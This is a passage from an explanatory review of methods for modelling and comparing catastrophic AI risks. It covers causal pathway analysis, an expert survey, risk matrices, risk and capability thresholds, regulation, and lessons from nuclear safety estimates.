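The final claim is the hardest to support. One of Bales's examples of harm is the WannaCry cyberattack, which cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. Destroying humanity's long-term potential would take a huge number of such attacks, or much stronger feedback than anyone has measured. Bales calls the routes speculative and claims only that they are plausible enough to investigate.

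Bales also mentions effects that could reduce harm. AI could make governments more effective, and dramatic accidents could lead to regulation that prevents other harms. Bales mostly sets these effects aside to study how things could go badly wrong. This is reasonable for someone exploring a danger, but a probability estimate would have to include them.

### Tools for systems with feedback

Chin's linearity dimension draws on the work of Charles Perrow, who classified systems by how predictably their parts interact and how tightly they are coupled. The parts of a nuclear power plant interact unpredictably and are tightly coupled, so small failures can quickly turn into a disaster. The parts of a university also interact in complicated ways, but they are loosely coupled, so a mistake in one department rarely closes another. Extra safety devices can make accidents more likely because they add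 parts that can interact.

This approach shows which systems are prone to such accidents but doesn't produce a list of steps or a probability. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) cites the 2010 Flash Crash as an example of a feedback loop and suggests that more fast-moving AI agents could make such instability more common. A practical response is to loosen the coupling, as stock exchanges do when they pause trading after a sharp fall.

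For non-linear risks, Chin recommends Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a search for unsafe commands and missing feedback. According to *From Silos to Systems* (2024), Nancy Leveson and John Thomas developed it from Leveson's earlier model of accidents. Analysts first decide which losses they want to prevent. They then draw who or what controls each process and what information comes back, and ask when giving a command wrongly, too early, too late or not at all could be unsafe. Finally, they look for what could cause this to happen.

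In the heatwave blackout, one such command would disconnect a country's grid from its neighbours. The command is unsafe if it comes after the failure has already spread, or so early that a neighbour may lose electricity it needs. The result is a list of unsafe commands and their possible causes, without probabilities.

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applied STPA to a published safety case and found that it could identify causes that less structured methods may miss. STPA should also suit the heatwave blackout, where engineers control specific machines. It is harder to apply to gradual disempowerment, because nobody controls a culture or an economy the way an operator controls a grid.

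System dynamics deals with feedback most directly. Jay Forrester developed it to simulate quantities that build up or run down over time, such as the number of unemployed people. Modellers specify what increases and decreases each quantity, how the quantities affect one another, and how long the effects take. A computer calculates the results step by step, so the modellers can see whether a problem grows or fades and test possible interventions. The disinformation example is a very simple model of this kind.

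Kasirzadeh recommends such simulations but leaves them to future work. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) uses the same ideas to describe in words how people come to rely too heavily on AI for difficult decisions. Such a description can reveal a feedback loop but can't show whether it is strong enough to matter.

Morphological analysis, which the astronomer Fritz Zwicky developed, generates scenarios instead of simulating them. Analysts choose several dimensions, list the possible values of each, and remove combinations whose values are incompatible. For example, three rates of AI progress, three levels of government control and three kinds of public reaction make 27 combinations. If the analysts decide that the fastest progress is incompatible with the strictest control, they remove three combinations and 24 remain.

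Kyle Kilian and colleagues have used morphological analysis to set out possible futures for AI. SaferAI took a similar approach when it selected from 560 combinations of actor, target and attack. The method could partly answer Jedlička's complaint, because including public reaction as a dimension forces analysts to consider futures in which people resist. It doesn't provide probabilities or show how one scenario turns into another.

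### Can a diffuse risk be cut into checkable links?

Researchers who quantify pathways are cautious about diffuse risks. Murray and colleagues intend SaferAI's method to work for weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation, but they don't claim it applies to more diffuse risks that rely on cascading effects over time, such as labour market disruption. Jackson and colleagues also leave job losses out of their review. They conclude that current methods can't handle the number of variables in AI risk or the changing interactions between them.

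These omissions matter because job losses are central to gradual disempowerment and appear in both Kasirzadeh's and Bales's accounts. If a government adds up only the quantified risks, it will in effect count the omitted ones as zero.

One reply is that even a diffuse risk consists of links that people can check separately. Chin turns part of the gradual disempowerment argument into such a chain, in which AI replaces workers until they can no longer afford what they need. Researchers can test whether companies that adopt AI employ fewer people, and governments can break the chain by making sure people without jobs have enough to live on. But Chin's chain covers only the economy. Kulveit and colleagues think such a safeguard might not last, because companies could use their profits to influence governments and culture.

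Researchers can also check some of those links, for example by studying whether governments that rely less on taxing their citizens are less responsive to them. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the share of national income that goes to AI, how many major corporate decisions are made mainly by AI systems, and how much widely consumed culture comes from people. *Expert Assessment* (2025) takes a similar approach to environmental harm, separating the economic and political conditions that shape AI from the ways AI spreads the damage.

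Analysts can even fit a loop into a Bayesian network by giving each variable a separate copy for each year. Disinformation in 2027 then affects unemployment in 2028, which affects disinformation in 2029, and no arrow leads backwards. The calculation is simple if each link stays equally strong from year to year. But Kasirzadeh and Bales argue that society becomes weaker as harms accumulate, so experts would also have to estimate how the links change.

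Checking links can therefore refute a story about gradual catastrophe, or show where to intervene, more easily than it can confirm the story. Bales's example loop would fail if unemployment had no effect on people's susceptibility to disinformation, but even if it had some effect, the loop might be harmless. In the invented example, links that add 20 cents per dollar raise the total damage by only a quarter, while links that add 90 cents multiply it by ten. To tell these cases apart, researchers would need to know how strong the links are, including those that limit the harm, in societies that use far more AI than any has so far.

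## How are catastrophic AI risks compared, and limits set, with such models?

A government may have to choose between protecting power grids, watching for new viruses and slowing a gradual loss of control. The existing estimates are hard to compare because SaferAI measures cybercrime in dollars a year, Righetti measures epidemics in deaths a year, Carlsmith gives the chance of a takeover by 2070, and nobody has a figure for gradual disempowerment. Analysts have to express these risks in the same terms to compare them, and somebody also has to decide how much risk is too much before setting limits.

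### Putting risks in the same terms

Comparing dollars with deaths puts a price on a life, even if only implicitly. Many definitions of a catastrophe treat a number of deaths and an amount of damage as equally bad, and dividing the damage by the deaths gives that price. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) report in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* that xAI, the company behind the Grok models, used 100 deaths or $1 billion in its 2025 framework. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used a million deaths or $100 billion for the survey of 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*.

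| Definition | Deaths | Damage | Implied price of a life |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's Senate Bill 53 | 50 | $1 billion | $20 million |
| xAI's 2025 framework | 100 | $1 billion | $10 million |
| Wisakanto and colleagues, level 5 | 3.5 million | $35 trillion | $10 million |
| Saeri and colleagues, "catastrophic" | 1 million | $100 billion | $100,000 |

Probably nobody chose these dollar values for a life deliberately, but they can change how risks rank. Righetti estimates that AI could add 12,000 expected deaths a year from deliberate epidemics. That is as bad as $120 billion of cybercrime if a life is valued at $10 million, but only $1.2 billion if a life is valued at $100,000. Analysts can avoid choosing a value by reporting deaths and dollars separately, but then somebody else has to weigh them against each other.

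The estimates also have to cover the same period. A 1% chance each year is about a 5% chance over five years, so the same risk looks much smaller in an annual estimate. This conversion assumes that every year is equally dangerous, which is doubtful while AI systems are improving quickly.

Third, the estimates must use the same counterfactual, meaning the situation that the analyst compares the risk with. SaferAI compares attackers who use AI with attackers who don't. Many AI companies instead compare a new model with the models people can already get. This measures how much one release changes the risk, which a company needs to know, but not how dangerous the situation has become. If each new model raises a risk by 20% compared with the one before, no single release looks alarming, but after five the risk is about two and a half times as high. Jackson and colleagues warn that such comparisons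 can gradually make an intolerable risk seem normal.

Analysts should also treat uncertainty the same way for each risk. Comparing the top of Righetti's range for a deliberate epidemic with a central estimate for cyberattacks would make the epidemic look worse, relative to cyberattacks, than comparing two central estimates would.

### Why the average isn't enough

Kaplan and Garrick's objection to averages matters when a government has to choose between two risks. In an invented example, AI-assisted attacks on hospitals have a 50% chance of killing 100 people in any given year and a 5% chance of killing 1,000. Over the same period, engineered viruses have a 1% chance of killing 1,000 people, a 0.04% chance of killing 100,000, and a one-in-200,000 chance of killing 10 million. Both risks average 100 expected deaths a year.

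Adding up the probabilities of all outcomes at least as bad as a given level shows the difference:

| Deaths, at least | Hospital attacks, annual chance | Engineered viruses, annual chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 55% | 1.04% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 1.04% |
| 100,000 | 0 | 0.04% |
| 10 million | 0 | 0.0005% |

On a graph with severity on the horizontal axis and probability on the vertical axis, the hospital curve starts high and drops to zero after 1,000 deaths, while the virus curve starts low and continues to 10 million. The area under each curve is the expected number of deaths, so a tall, narrow curve can represent the same expected number as a low, wide one.

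A government that mainly wants to prevent deaths in an ordinary year would start with the hospitals, while one more concerned with preventing catastrophes would start with the viruses. However, half of the expected deaths from viruses come from the one-in-200,000 event, whose probability is the hardest to estimate. If its true probability were ten times lower, expected deaths from viruses would fall from 100 to 55.

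### What 272 experts thought

Analysts have drawn hardly any such curves for AI. Saeri and colleagues, at MIT and the University of Queensland, asked experts for rough versions instead. For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, according to how likely they thought each level of harm was between late 2025 and late 2030.

The study had three rounds. In September 2025 the experts gave their first answers and could add reasons. In October they saw how the others had answered, read their anonymized reasons, and could revise their own answers. They did the same again in November, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all three rounds. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of ratings per risk ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for AI systems whose decisions people can't explain.

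These five risks had the highest average severity if companies and governments take no additional measures:

| Risk | Average severity, 1 to 5 | Chance of catastrophe | 95% interval | Chance with practical measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9% to 26.4% | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0% to 21.6% | 7% |
| Cyberattacks and weapons | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1% to 27.5% | 12% |
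| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1% to 24.8% | 11% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9% to 18.1% | 5% to 10% |

The intervals show how much the average answer might change with different experts, not how close that answer is to the truth. They overlap so much that the order of the five risks means little. The averages also hide the worst cases, as they did for the hospitals and viruses. For example, false information has almost the same average severity as dangerous capabilities, but a much lower chance of catastrophe.

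The finding that 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome also assumes no additional measures. The experts separately considered a future in which companies and governments make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks. Even then, five risks stayed above 10%: the three in the table, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. All 24 stayed at 5% or more. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of these efforts short and acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies.

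Adding these figures together doesn't give the total risk. If 18 independent risks each had exactly a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. If the same events caused all 18, that chance would be 10%. The experts didn't estimate this combined probability.

The categories overlap too. An AI system that helps somebody make a biological weapon fits under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. Competition between developers could make most of the other risks worse, so its 16.6% presumably includes catastrophes that experts also counted under other categories. The survey ranks competition and a biological attack side by side, although on a diagram of pathways competition would be near the start and the attack near the end.

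The ranking also depends on the question asked. When Saeri and colleagues asked all the experts to pick the three risks that concerned them most, excessive reliance on AI came eighth, though it was only twentieth by severity. The experts may have picked risks that were in the news, or considered things that the severity scale leaves out.

### Can the survey stand beside a modelled estimate?

The survey gives a 21% chance of catastrophe from AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks over five years. Righetti's 1% a year for a deliberate epidemic comes to about 5% over the same period. It is tempting to conclude that the experts are four times as worried, but the two figures describe different things:

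| | Survey | Righetti |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | Anyone, including states | Individuals and groups of up to five |
| Means | Weapons of any kind, and cyberattacks | Viruses |
| Harm | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion, or something comparable | Over 10,000 deaths |
| AI capability | Whatever the expert expects by 2030 | Already past two specified levels |

Both estimates could be right. Readers can easily forget that the survey's definition of a catastrophe doesn't require deaths. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* opened with a one-in-five chance of dangerous weapons capabilities or mass harm "that could kill millions", but an expert who expected $100 billion of damage and no deaths would also have chosen "catastrophic".

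Ongoing losses may reach the financial threshold without a single disaster. Saeri and colleagues first planned to set it at $10 billion, but raised it because some of the risks already cost more than that every year. An expert who added up losses over five years would count a steady $10 billion a year as $50 billion, half the raised threshold. By contrast, forecasters in earlier tournaments gave probabilities of only 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but they were forecasting a catastrophe that kills more than 800 million people.

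The experts may also have been unusually worried. Many volunteered, they rated only their own fields, and earlier research found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. The survey is not a fully independent check on the models either, because Chin, Murray and Jackson co-authored the study, and many of its co-authors took part as experts.

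Both the survey and the models depend on expert judgement, but only the models set out a causal pathway. If a new test shows that AI helps twice as many people make a virus, Righetti can change one factor and recalculate, but Saeri and colleagues would have to survey their experts again. If two of those experts disagree, nobody can trace the disagreement to a particular step, because they may have imagined different events. The survey is more useful for deciding which models to build next. It also gives a figure for risks that are hard to model, such as the concentration of power.

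### Risk matrices

When probabilities are very uncertain, many organisations use a risk matrix, a grid that combines a few levels of likelihood with a few levels of severity. Each cell has a label and usually a colour. A simple one might look like this:

| Annual chance | Under 100 deaths | 100 to 10,000 deaths | Over 10,000 deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10% | Medium | High | High |
| 1% to 10% | Low | Medium | High |
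| Under 1% | Low | Low | Medium |

In this matrix, an 11% chance of 110 deaths is a "high" risk and a 9% chance of 9,000 deaths is a "medium" one, even though the second has 67 times as many expected deaths. A one-in-a-million chance of 20,000 deaths is also in the same "medium" cell as a one-in-200 chance of a billion deaths.

The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox described such faults in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). He calculated that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than one in ten randomly chosen pairs of risks. If severe harms tend to be less likely than mild ones, as is usual for catastrophes, a matrix can produce worse decisions than choosing at random. Cox also pointed out that two people can put the same risk in different cells, and that the cells don't show where money would reduce risk most, because they leave out what each countermeasure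 costs and achieves.

Another problem is that breaking a risk into scenarios can lower its rating without reducing the danger. In the matrix above, a 12% chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people is "high". If an analyst splits this risk into three types of attack with a 4% chance each, all three are "medium".

Matrices are easy to read, and giving a rough category may be more honest than giving a percentage nobody can defend. Wisakanto and colleagues reduce the faults of matrices by using numerical bands and more levels, but their top severity level still has no upper limit. Jackson and colleagues add that labels such as "high" and "medium" are too coarse to track small changes in what AI can do, so a risk could grow for years without its label changing.

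### From scenarios to a limit

A limit on risk must specify a level of harm and the highest acceptable probability of harm at least that bad. Suppose a government decides that no risk should have more than a one-in-10,000 chance each year of killing at least 100,000 people. The hospital attacks meet this limit and the engineered viruses exceed it by a factor of about four, even though both would get the same result under a limit on expected deaths.

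To apply the limit to an AI model, analysts add up the probabilities of all the scenarios that reach that level of harm. For example, a developer might have modelled three scenarios, with annual probabilities of 3, 2 and 1 in 100,000. These total 6 in 100,000 (simple addition is accurate enough for probabilities this small). The limit is 10 in 100,000, which leaves 4 in 100,000 for scenarios nobody has modelled. If those scenarios are together as likely as the three known ones, the true total is 12 in 100,000 and the AI model exceeds the limit.

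Whether a model passes can also depend on how uncertainty is handled. If the developer's best estimate is 6 in 100,000 but the upper end of its range is 30 in 100,000, the model passes on the best estimate but fails on the cautious upper one. In their September 2026 paper on the expert workshop, Jackson and colleagues suggest that setting thresholds may require cautious assumptions and upper-bound estimates.

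Whoever sets a limit also has to decide whom it covers. If it applies to each company separately, ten companies could each stay just below it while the public faces almost ten times the intended risk.

Ziosi and colleagues say that in established risk management, organisations set the criteria for acceptable risk during planning, before anyone analyses the risk. Otherwise, a company could estimate the risk first and then choose a limit slightly above the estimate.

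None of this shows where the limit should be. The MIT AI Risk Repository argues that most established frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. Saeri and colleagues cite American dam safety guidelines for this claim. The comparison is reasonable for a million deaths, but the guidelines weren't written for some of the other outcomes that the survey calls catastrophic, such as the collapse of democratic norms.

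Jackson and colleagues call the choice of a limit a social question rather than a statistical one. They note that most people exposed to AI-enabled cyberattacks never agreed to the risk and have little influence over those who control it. The surveyed experts similarly considered users and the general public the most vulnerable, but AI developers and governments the most responsible.

Some people reject the idea of an acceptable probability for certain risks. The treaties on chemical and biological weapons ban these weapons outright instead of limiting the chance that somebody uses them. Campaigners for "red lines" in AI want similar prohibitions.

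### Setting a threshold with a Bayesian network

SaferAI's method starts with particular attacks. In January 2026, Jackson and colleagues proposed starting instead with the threshold and building a Bayesian network of everything that affects whether AI has crossed it.

One sample threshold is crossed when AI changes attackers' methods so much that defenders can't keep up, or when it causes a rapid or dramatic shift in threats. This is admittedly still vague, but the network is supposed to make it measurable by splitting it into variables.

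In a model of phishing, for example, one variable is how much AI has increased the number of attacks, with four possible answers. The answer might depend on how easily criminals can get AI tools with offensive abilities and how well companies detect fraudulent messages. The final variable describes the overall risk as low, medium, high or intolerable.

The probabilities can come from AI tests, records of attacks and expert opinion. An expert's estimate counts as a certain number of observed cases, with a higher number for a more confident expert, so real data can gradually outweigh it. But real data can be hard to interpret. An industry group recorded about 275,000 phishing attacks in the second quarter of 2020 and 1.13 million in the same quarter of 2025, but these totals don't show how much of the increase came from AI. Jackson and colleagues also warn that security companies may exaggerate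 threats to sell their products.

A small network with invented numbers shows how this could work. Suppose the chance of an intolerable risk depends on whether criminals have highly capable AI tools and whether defences fall behind:

| | Defences fall behind | Defences keep up |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals have capable tools | 30% | 5% |
| Criminals don't have them | 4% | 1% |

If there is a 40% chance that criminals have the tools and an independent 50% chance that defences fall behind, the overall chance of an intolerable risk is 8.5%. A government that has decided to act at 10% would wait.

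Then investigators find that criminals do have the tools. The chance that the risk is intolerable rises to 17.5%, and the government acts. According to the network, it would have to reduce the chance that defences fall behind from 50% to 20% to get back to 10%. The government can also use the network to reason from effect to cause. If anyone had learned that the risk was intolerable before knowing whether criminals had the tools, the chance that they had them would have been 82%.

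The example also shows that people have to set two limits for the network. They must define "intolerable" and then decide how likely an intolerable outcome must be before they act. Jackson and colleagues offer a method for the calculation but do not set a final threshold.

Ecologists and engineers already use Bayesian networks where data are scarce, for instance to study ship collisions and chain reactions of accidents in chemical plants. AI may be harder to model this way because the threats and defences keep changing. Jackson and colleagues stress that somebody has to keep supplying evidence and reviewing both the network's structure and its numbers.

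The workshop paper compares this proposal with SaferAI's method, and its authors include people who worked on each. SaferAI's method describes individual attacks in more detail, while the Bayesian network covers the wider conditions, including defences. Jackson and colleagues conclude that analysts will need several models, because a model that is good for checking whether a risk has crossed a limit may be bad for identifying which safeguard works best. Several models can be useful even when their totals differ. If annual damage is $1 billion in one model and $5 billion in another, but the same safeguard prevents the most harm in both, a government can start with that safeguard.

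### Capability thresholds

Most AI companies don't set limits on risk. They set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they promise additional safeguards or restrictions. Jackson and colleagues collected the thresholds for cyberattacks that companies had published by January 2026, including these:

| Company and level | The company acts if its model can |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of important security flaws |
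| OpenAI, Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
| Google DeepMind | Give "sufficient uplift" with high-impact attacks to cause additional harm on a severe scale |
| Microsoft, High | Give "meaningful uplift" to attackers with low to medium skill |
| Magic | Help experts find unknown flaws or break critical infrastructure at a tenth of the cost or less |

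The main advantage of these thresholds is that a company can test for them before anyone gets hurt, without knowing how many criminals there are or what they want. It can also act while it is still unsure. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that its GPT-6 Astra model had reached the Critical level, and paused any internal work on it that didn't meet stronger controls. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra then became its first model at that level. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get its full cyber abilities.

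The Critical level doesn't show how much harm Astra is likely to cause. A government that knew only two models' levels couldn't tell which was more dangerous, because a Critical model with strong safeguards might be less dangerous than a High model that anyone can download and modify.

Jackson and colleagues list further weaknesses in these thresholds. Companies rarely define words such as "meaningful" and "sufficient". They often don't say what they compare the model with, or whether they test it with beginners or experts. Thresholds are also yes-or-no, so a model just below one counts as safe. Many thresholds concern spectacular new attacks, although AI could do great damage by making ordinary ones cheaper and more common.

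Risk thresholds avoid several of these problems. They limit the harm itself, take safeguards and defences into account, and allow comparisons between viruses, cyberattacks and other dangers. Their main weakness is the quality of the estimates. If the limit for a deliberate epidemic were 1% a year, Righetti's central estimate would equal the limit, and the 90% interval would run from far below it to 13 times the limit. A company that calculates its own risk could also choose favourable assumptions, which outsiders would find harder to check than a test score.

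A developer can use a risk threshold to set a capability threshold. Suppose its risk model gives these results for a chosen set of test tasks:

| Hardest tasks that the AI model can solve | Annual chance of 100,000 deaths |
|---|---|
| Easy | 1 in 50,000 |
| Medium | 1 in 20,000 |
| Hard | 1 in 8,000 |

With a limit of one in 10,000, the developer needs additional safeguards before its AI model can solve the hard tasks. If the safeguards would halve the risk from such a model to one in 16,000, it could stay within the limit. The developer can then rely on tests for everyday decisions, and recalculate the risk when attackers or defences change. Leonie Koessler and colleagues recommended roughly this combination in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), because they thought risk estimates were not yet reliable enough to base such decisions on directly.

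### What the law requires and what companies do

European rules now require both pathways and estimates. Under Measure 3.3 of the European Commission's code of practice, signatories must model systemic risks with "state of the art" methods. According to the workshop paper, the code doesn't define these methods, and experts disagree on what they are.

Measure 3.4 requires developers to estimate the probability and severity of the harm, but not necessarily in numbers. They can use a probability distribution, a score or a risk matrix, despite Cox's objections to risk matrices. The code also expects developers to define risk levels by their models' capabilities, and lets them add risk estimates. A developer can therefore follow the code without setting a maximum probability of catastrophe.

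California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they assess and address catastrophic risks. It specifies how much harm counts as catastrophic, but not what probability of that harm is too high. Its thresholds are used to decide whether a model has capabilities that could pose such a risk, so under this law too, a company can use capability thresholds alone.

New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to publish safety frameworks for severe harms, such as AI-assisted biological weapons, and to report serious safety incidents. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

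AI companies' frameworks describe some causal pathways, mostly without probabilities. One of the clearest is in Meta's 2025 framework, which starts with an outcome, such as AI breaking into a well-protected company network without human help. It then describes an attack that could lead there and the abilities the AI would need, such as solving complex hacking challenges as well as a professional. Analysts could use this chain to calculate risk by estimating the number of attackers, their chance of success and the damage.

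A few companies have used numbers in their thresholds. Magic's includes the tenfold fall in costs, and OpenAI suggested in an early framework that a model be treated as high-risk if it more than doubled attackers' productivity on key tasks. OpenAI later removed that figure, and Jackson and colleagues could not find out why. Six of the companies that promised a framework around the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had not published one by the time of the January 2026 paper.

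Developers can also change how they respond when a model crosses a threshold. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and now publishes risk reports and plans for improving safety. But it dropped its promise to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over competitors.

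## How can anyone tell whether a decomposition is right?

A developer that promises to keep a risk below one in 10,000 a year needs a model to calculate the risk. That model could be wrong because it leaves out a pathway, joins the steps in the wrong way or relies on bad estimates. Even if the total is correct, the estimates behind it may be wrong in ways that cancel out. Suppose a model gives both steps of an attack a 0.5 chance of success, for a total of 0.25. If the true chances are 0.25 and 1, the total is right, but the model doesn't show that nothing stops attackers at the second step.

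There are therefore four things to check:

| Test | Question | Is it possible for a catastrophe that has never happened? |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Does the model include the important pathways? | Partly. Other people can find missing pathways, but they can't show that none are left. |
| Structure | Are the steps necessary, and do they combine as the model assumes? | Partly, using experiments, accidents and near misses. |
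| Calibration | Do events with an estimated 20% chance happen about 20% of the time? | Only for early steps and for similar questions with known answers. |
| Outcome | Does the total match what happens? | Hardly. A long period without a catastrophe rules out only high probabilities. |

The last row is the biggest problem. It would take about 2,000 years without a deliberate epidemic to rule out, with 95% confidence, an annual chance above 0.15%, which is Righetti's estimate without AI help. A record from before AI is also weak evidence about the risk with AI.

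Jackson and colleagues point out in their paper on the expert workshop that nobody can show a risk model is valid without comparing it with outcomes, but people build these models to prevent those outcomes. They add that a model doesn't have to predict the future perfectly if it helps people make reasonable decisions.

Other industries accept calculated figures that nobody could check directly. Murray and colleagues cite the American rule that failures that would prevent an airliner from flying and landing safely must occur less than once in a billion flight hours. One aircraft would have to fly for more than 114,000 years to log that many hours. Engineers instead test the parts and calculate the overall failure rate, so they can be fairly confident about coverage, structure and calibration even when they can't test the outcome. AI risk models have far fewer parts that anyone can test.

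### What happened to the nuclear estimates

The best precedent is the US government's 1975 Reactor Safety Study. Jackson and colleagues call it the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure in a complex system, and they take it as an inspiration for work on AI. No commercial US reactor had suffered a major meltdown, so the researchers, led by Norman Rasmussen of MIT, had to estimate the probability from the failure rates of pumps, valves and people.

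They studied two plants and estimated the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year, with an upper bound of roughly one in 3,000. The executive summary put the yearly chance that 100 reactors would cause an accident with at least 1,000 deaths at one in a million, about the same as for a meteorite. That comparison counted only deaths soon after the accident, not deaths from cancer years later.

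In 1978 a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis judged the method sound and recommended using it more widely, but found weaknesses in the data, the statistics and the treatment of failures that share a cause. It concluded that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty, and said it could not tell whether the estimates were too high or too low. The group also thought that the executive summary described the study poorly, and that nobody could ever prove a fault tree complete. In January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary and stopped treating the overall risk figure as reliable.

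Two months later, a valve at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania stuck open, and the reactor slowly lost cooling water. The operators misunderstood what was happening and reduced the emergency cooling, and about half of the core melted. Regulators had concentrated on the sudden break of a large pipe, but the Reactor Safety Study had found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk. The accident supported the study's account of which pathways mattered.

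What the accident showed about the probability is less clear. American reactors had run for a little over 400 reactor-years by then, and at one in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of a core melt in that time was only about 2%. Yet the presidential commission that investigated the accident concluded from the study's figures that such an accident should have been expected. The answer depends partly on whether one counts melted cores or small leaks that operators handle badly, so anyone who plans to check a forecast needs to define the event beforehand.

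The longer record doesn't settle the matter either. American power reactors have now run for roughly 5,000 reactor-years, and Three Mile Island is still their only large core melt:

| Assumed chance of a core melt, per reactor-year | Expected number in 5,000 reactor-years | Chance of exactly one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20,000 (the study's estimate) | 0.25 | 19% |
| 1 in 3,000 (its upper bound) | 1.7 | 31% |
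| 1 in 600 | 8.3 | 0.2% |

The record fits both of the study's figures, although one is almost seven times the other. It counts against the third, the low end of an estimate that researchers for Oak Ridge National Laboratory published in 1982. They calculated how close each near miss between 1969 and 1979 had come to a core melt. Their figure may have been too high, or it may have been right for the 1970s and the changes after Three Mile Island made reactors safer.

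The Reactor Safety Study's figure looks too low against the worldwide record. By the time of the Fukushima accident in 2011, power reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years. At one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, the expected number was 0.7, but there had been five, in three accidents. The comparison is a little unfair, since Chernobyl had a very different design from the two American plants. But at Fukushima, one earthquake cut off outside power and caused the tsunami that flooded most of the backup generators, which is the kind of shared cause that worried the Lewis group.

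The nuclear analysts were better at identifying the important pathways than at estimating the total risk. AI analysts may find both harder. AI models, unlike reactor pumps, improve every few months, and nobody has experience with AI comparable to the thousands of reactor-years of nuclear operation.

### Planting false estimates

One way to check estimates without waiting for a disaster is to plant errors and see whether a reviewer notices them. Murray and colleagues sent a cybersecurity expert a model of ransomware attacks on small companies, with twelve probabilities to review. They had falsified three of the probabilities and rewritten the reasons to match. They warned him that the model might contain false values but didn't say which or how many.

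| Step | Original best guess | Altered best guess | Expert's reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the attackers' code | 50% | 85% | Probably a little high, perhaps 60% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 70% | 90% | A little high |
| Collecting files | 90% | 25% | Unlikely to be a serious obstacle for attackers |

He objected to all three, and each time his view was closer to the original than to the false version. This is encouraging, especially since the false reasons sounded plausible. Murray and colleagues conclude that the review process works as planned, at least for cyberattacks.

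One expert and three false estimates are weak evidence for such a strong conclusion. The expert knew to look for mistakes, and the published log doesn't include his reactions to the other nine probabilities. If he objected to only three of the twelve, the chance of picking the three false ones by luck was one in 220. If he objected to nine, that chance was 38%, and if he objected to all twelve, he was certain to include the false ones.

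The test also can't show that the original estimates were right, only that the expert found them more believable than the false ones. He and the team may have read the same industry reports, and the team had warned that its sources for all three steps were weak.

The altered figures do show why reviewers should look at individual steps. Attackers have a 32% chance of completing all three with the original values and a 19% chance with the false ones. The two increases partly cancel out the decrease, so someone who saw only the totals might have found both believable. A more informative test would use several reviewers, include some models with no false values, and publish every objection.

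### Why agreement isn't accuracy

If nine experts make independent errors of about 30%, the error in their average is only about 10%. But if they all also rely on a report that gives twice the true number of attacks, their average will be about twice what it should be, however many experts join the group. Discussion can bring their answers closer together without correcting this error.

Language models that simulate experts have the same problem to a greater degree. SaferAI tested its simulated experts' consistency by asking for estimates based on two different benchmarks, using AI systems with known scores on both. The estimates were always within 3.6 percentage points of each other. That rules out some kinds of carelessness, but the estimates could still all be too high or too low by a similar amount.

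In another check, the simulated experts closely followed the trends and reasoning of one group of human experts but not a second. We can't count this as a success without knowing which group was right. Jackson and colleagues also worry that using language models to estimate the danger of language models is circular.

One error can affect all of a team's models. The cyber models take benchmark scores as input, so if the tests fail to bring out everything an AI system can do, all nine models will underestimate the risk, and comparing them with one another won't reveal the error. Murray and colleagues expect that a full analysis would find this possible shortfall in the tests more important than any other single quantity.

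In a proposal from the workshop, Jackson and colleagues suggest that analysts build several risk models on different assumptions and combine the results, as weather forecasters do. They argue that confidence should increase when the results agree. Murray and colleagues, who also compare independent methods, point out that two methods can agree and both be wrong. Both views are reasonable, but agreement is much stronger evidence when the models use different data and different experts. Unlike analysts of catastrophic AI risk, weather forecasters find out the next day which models did well and can give those more weight.

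Analysts can test experts in a similar way by asking them questions from their own field whose answers the analysts already know. If an expert's 90% ranges contain the true value only half the time, the expert is overconfident and should have less influence on the result. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a widely used method for testing and weighting experts this way. SaferAI gave its experts simple calibration exercises but weighted every expert equally.

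Good results on such questions don't guarantee good judgement about catastrophes. An analyst might need about 100 of somebody's 10% forecasts to check whether they are reliable, but would need tens of thousands of one-in-10,000 forecasts. An expert can be well calibrated about how often companies fall for phishing and still have no idea how likely an attack is to black out a continent.

### Testing one link in a laboratory

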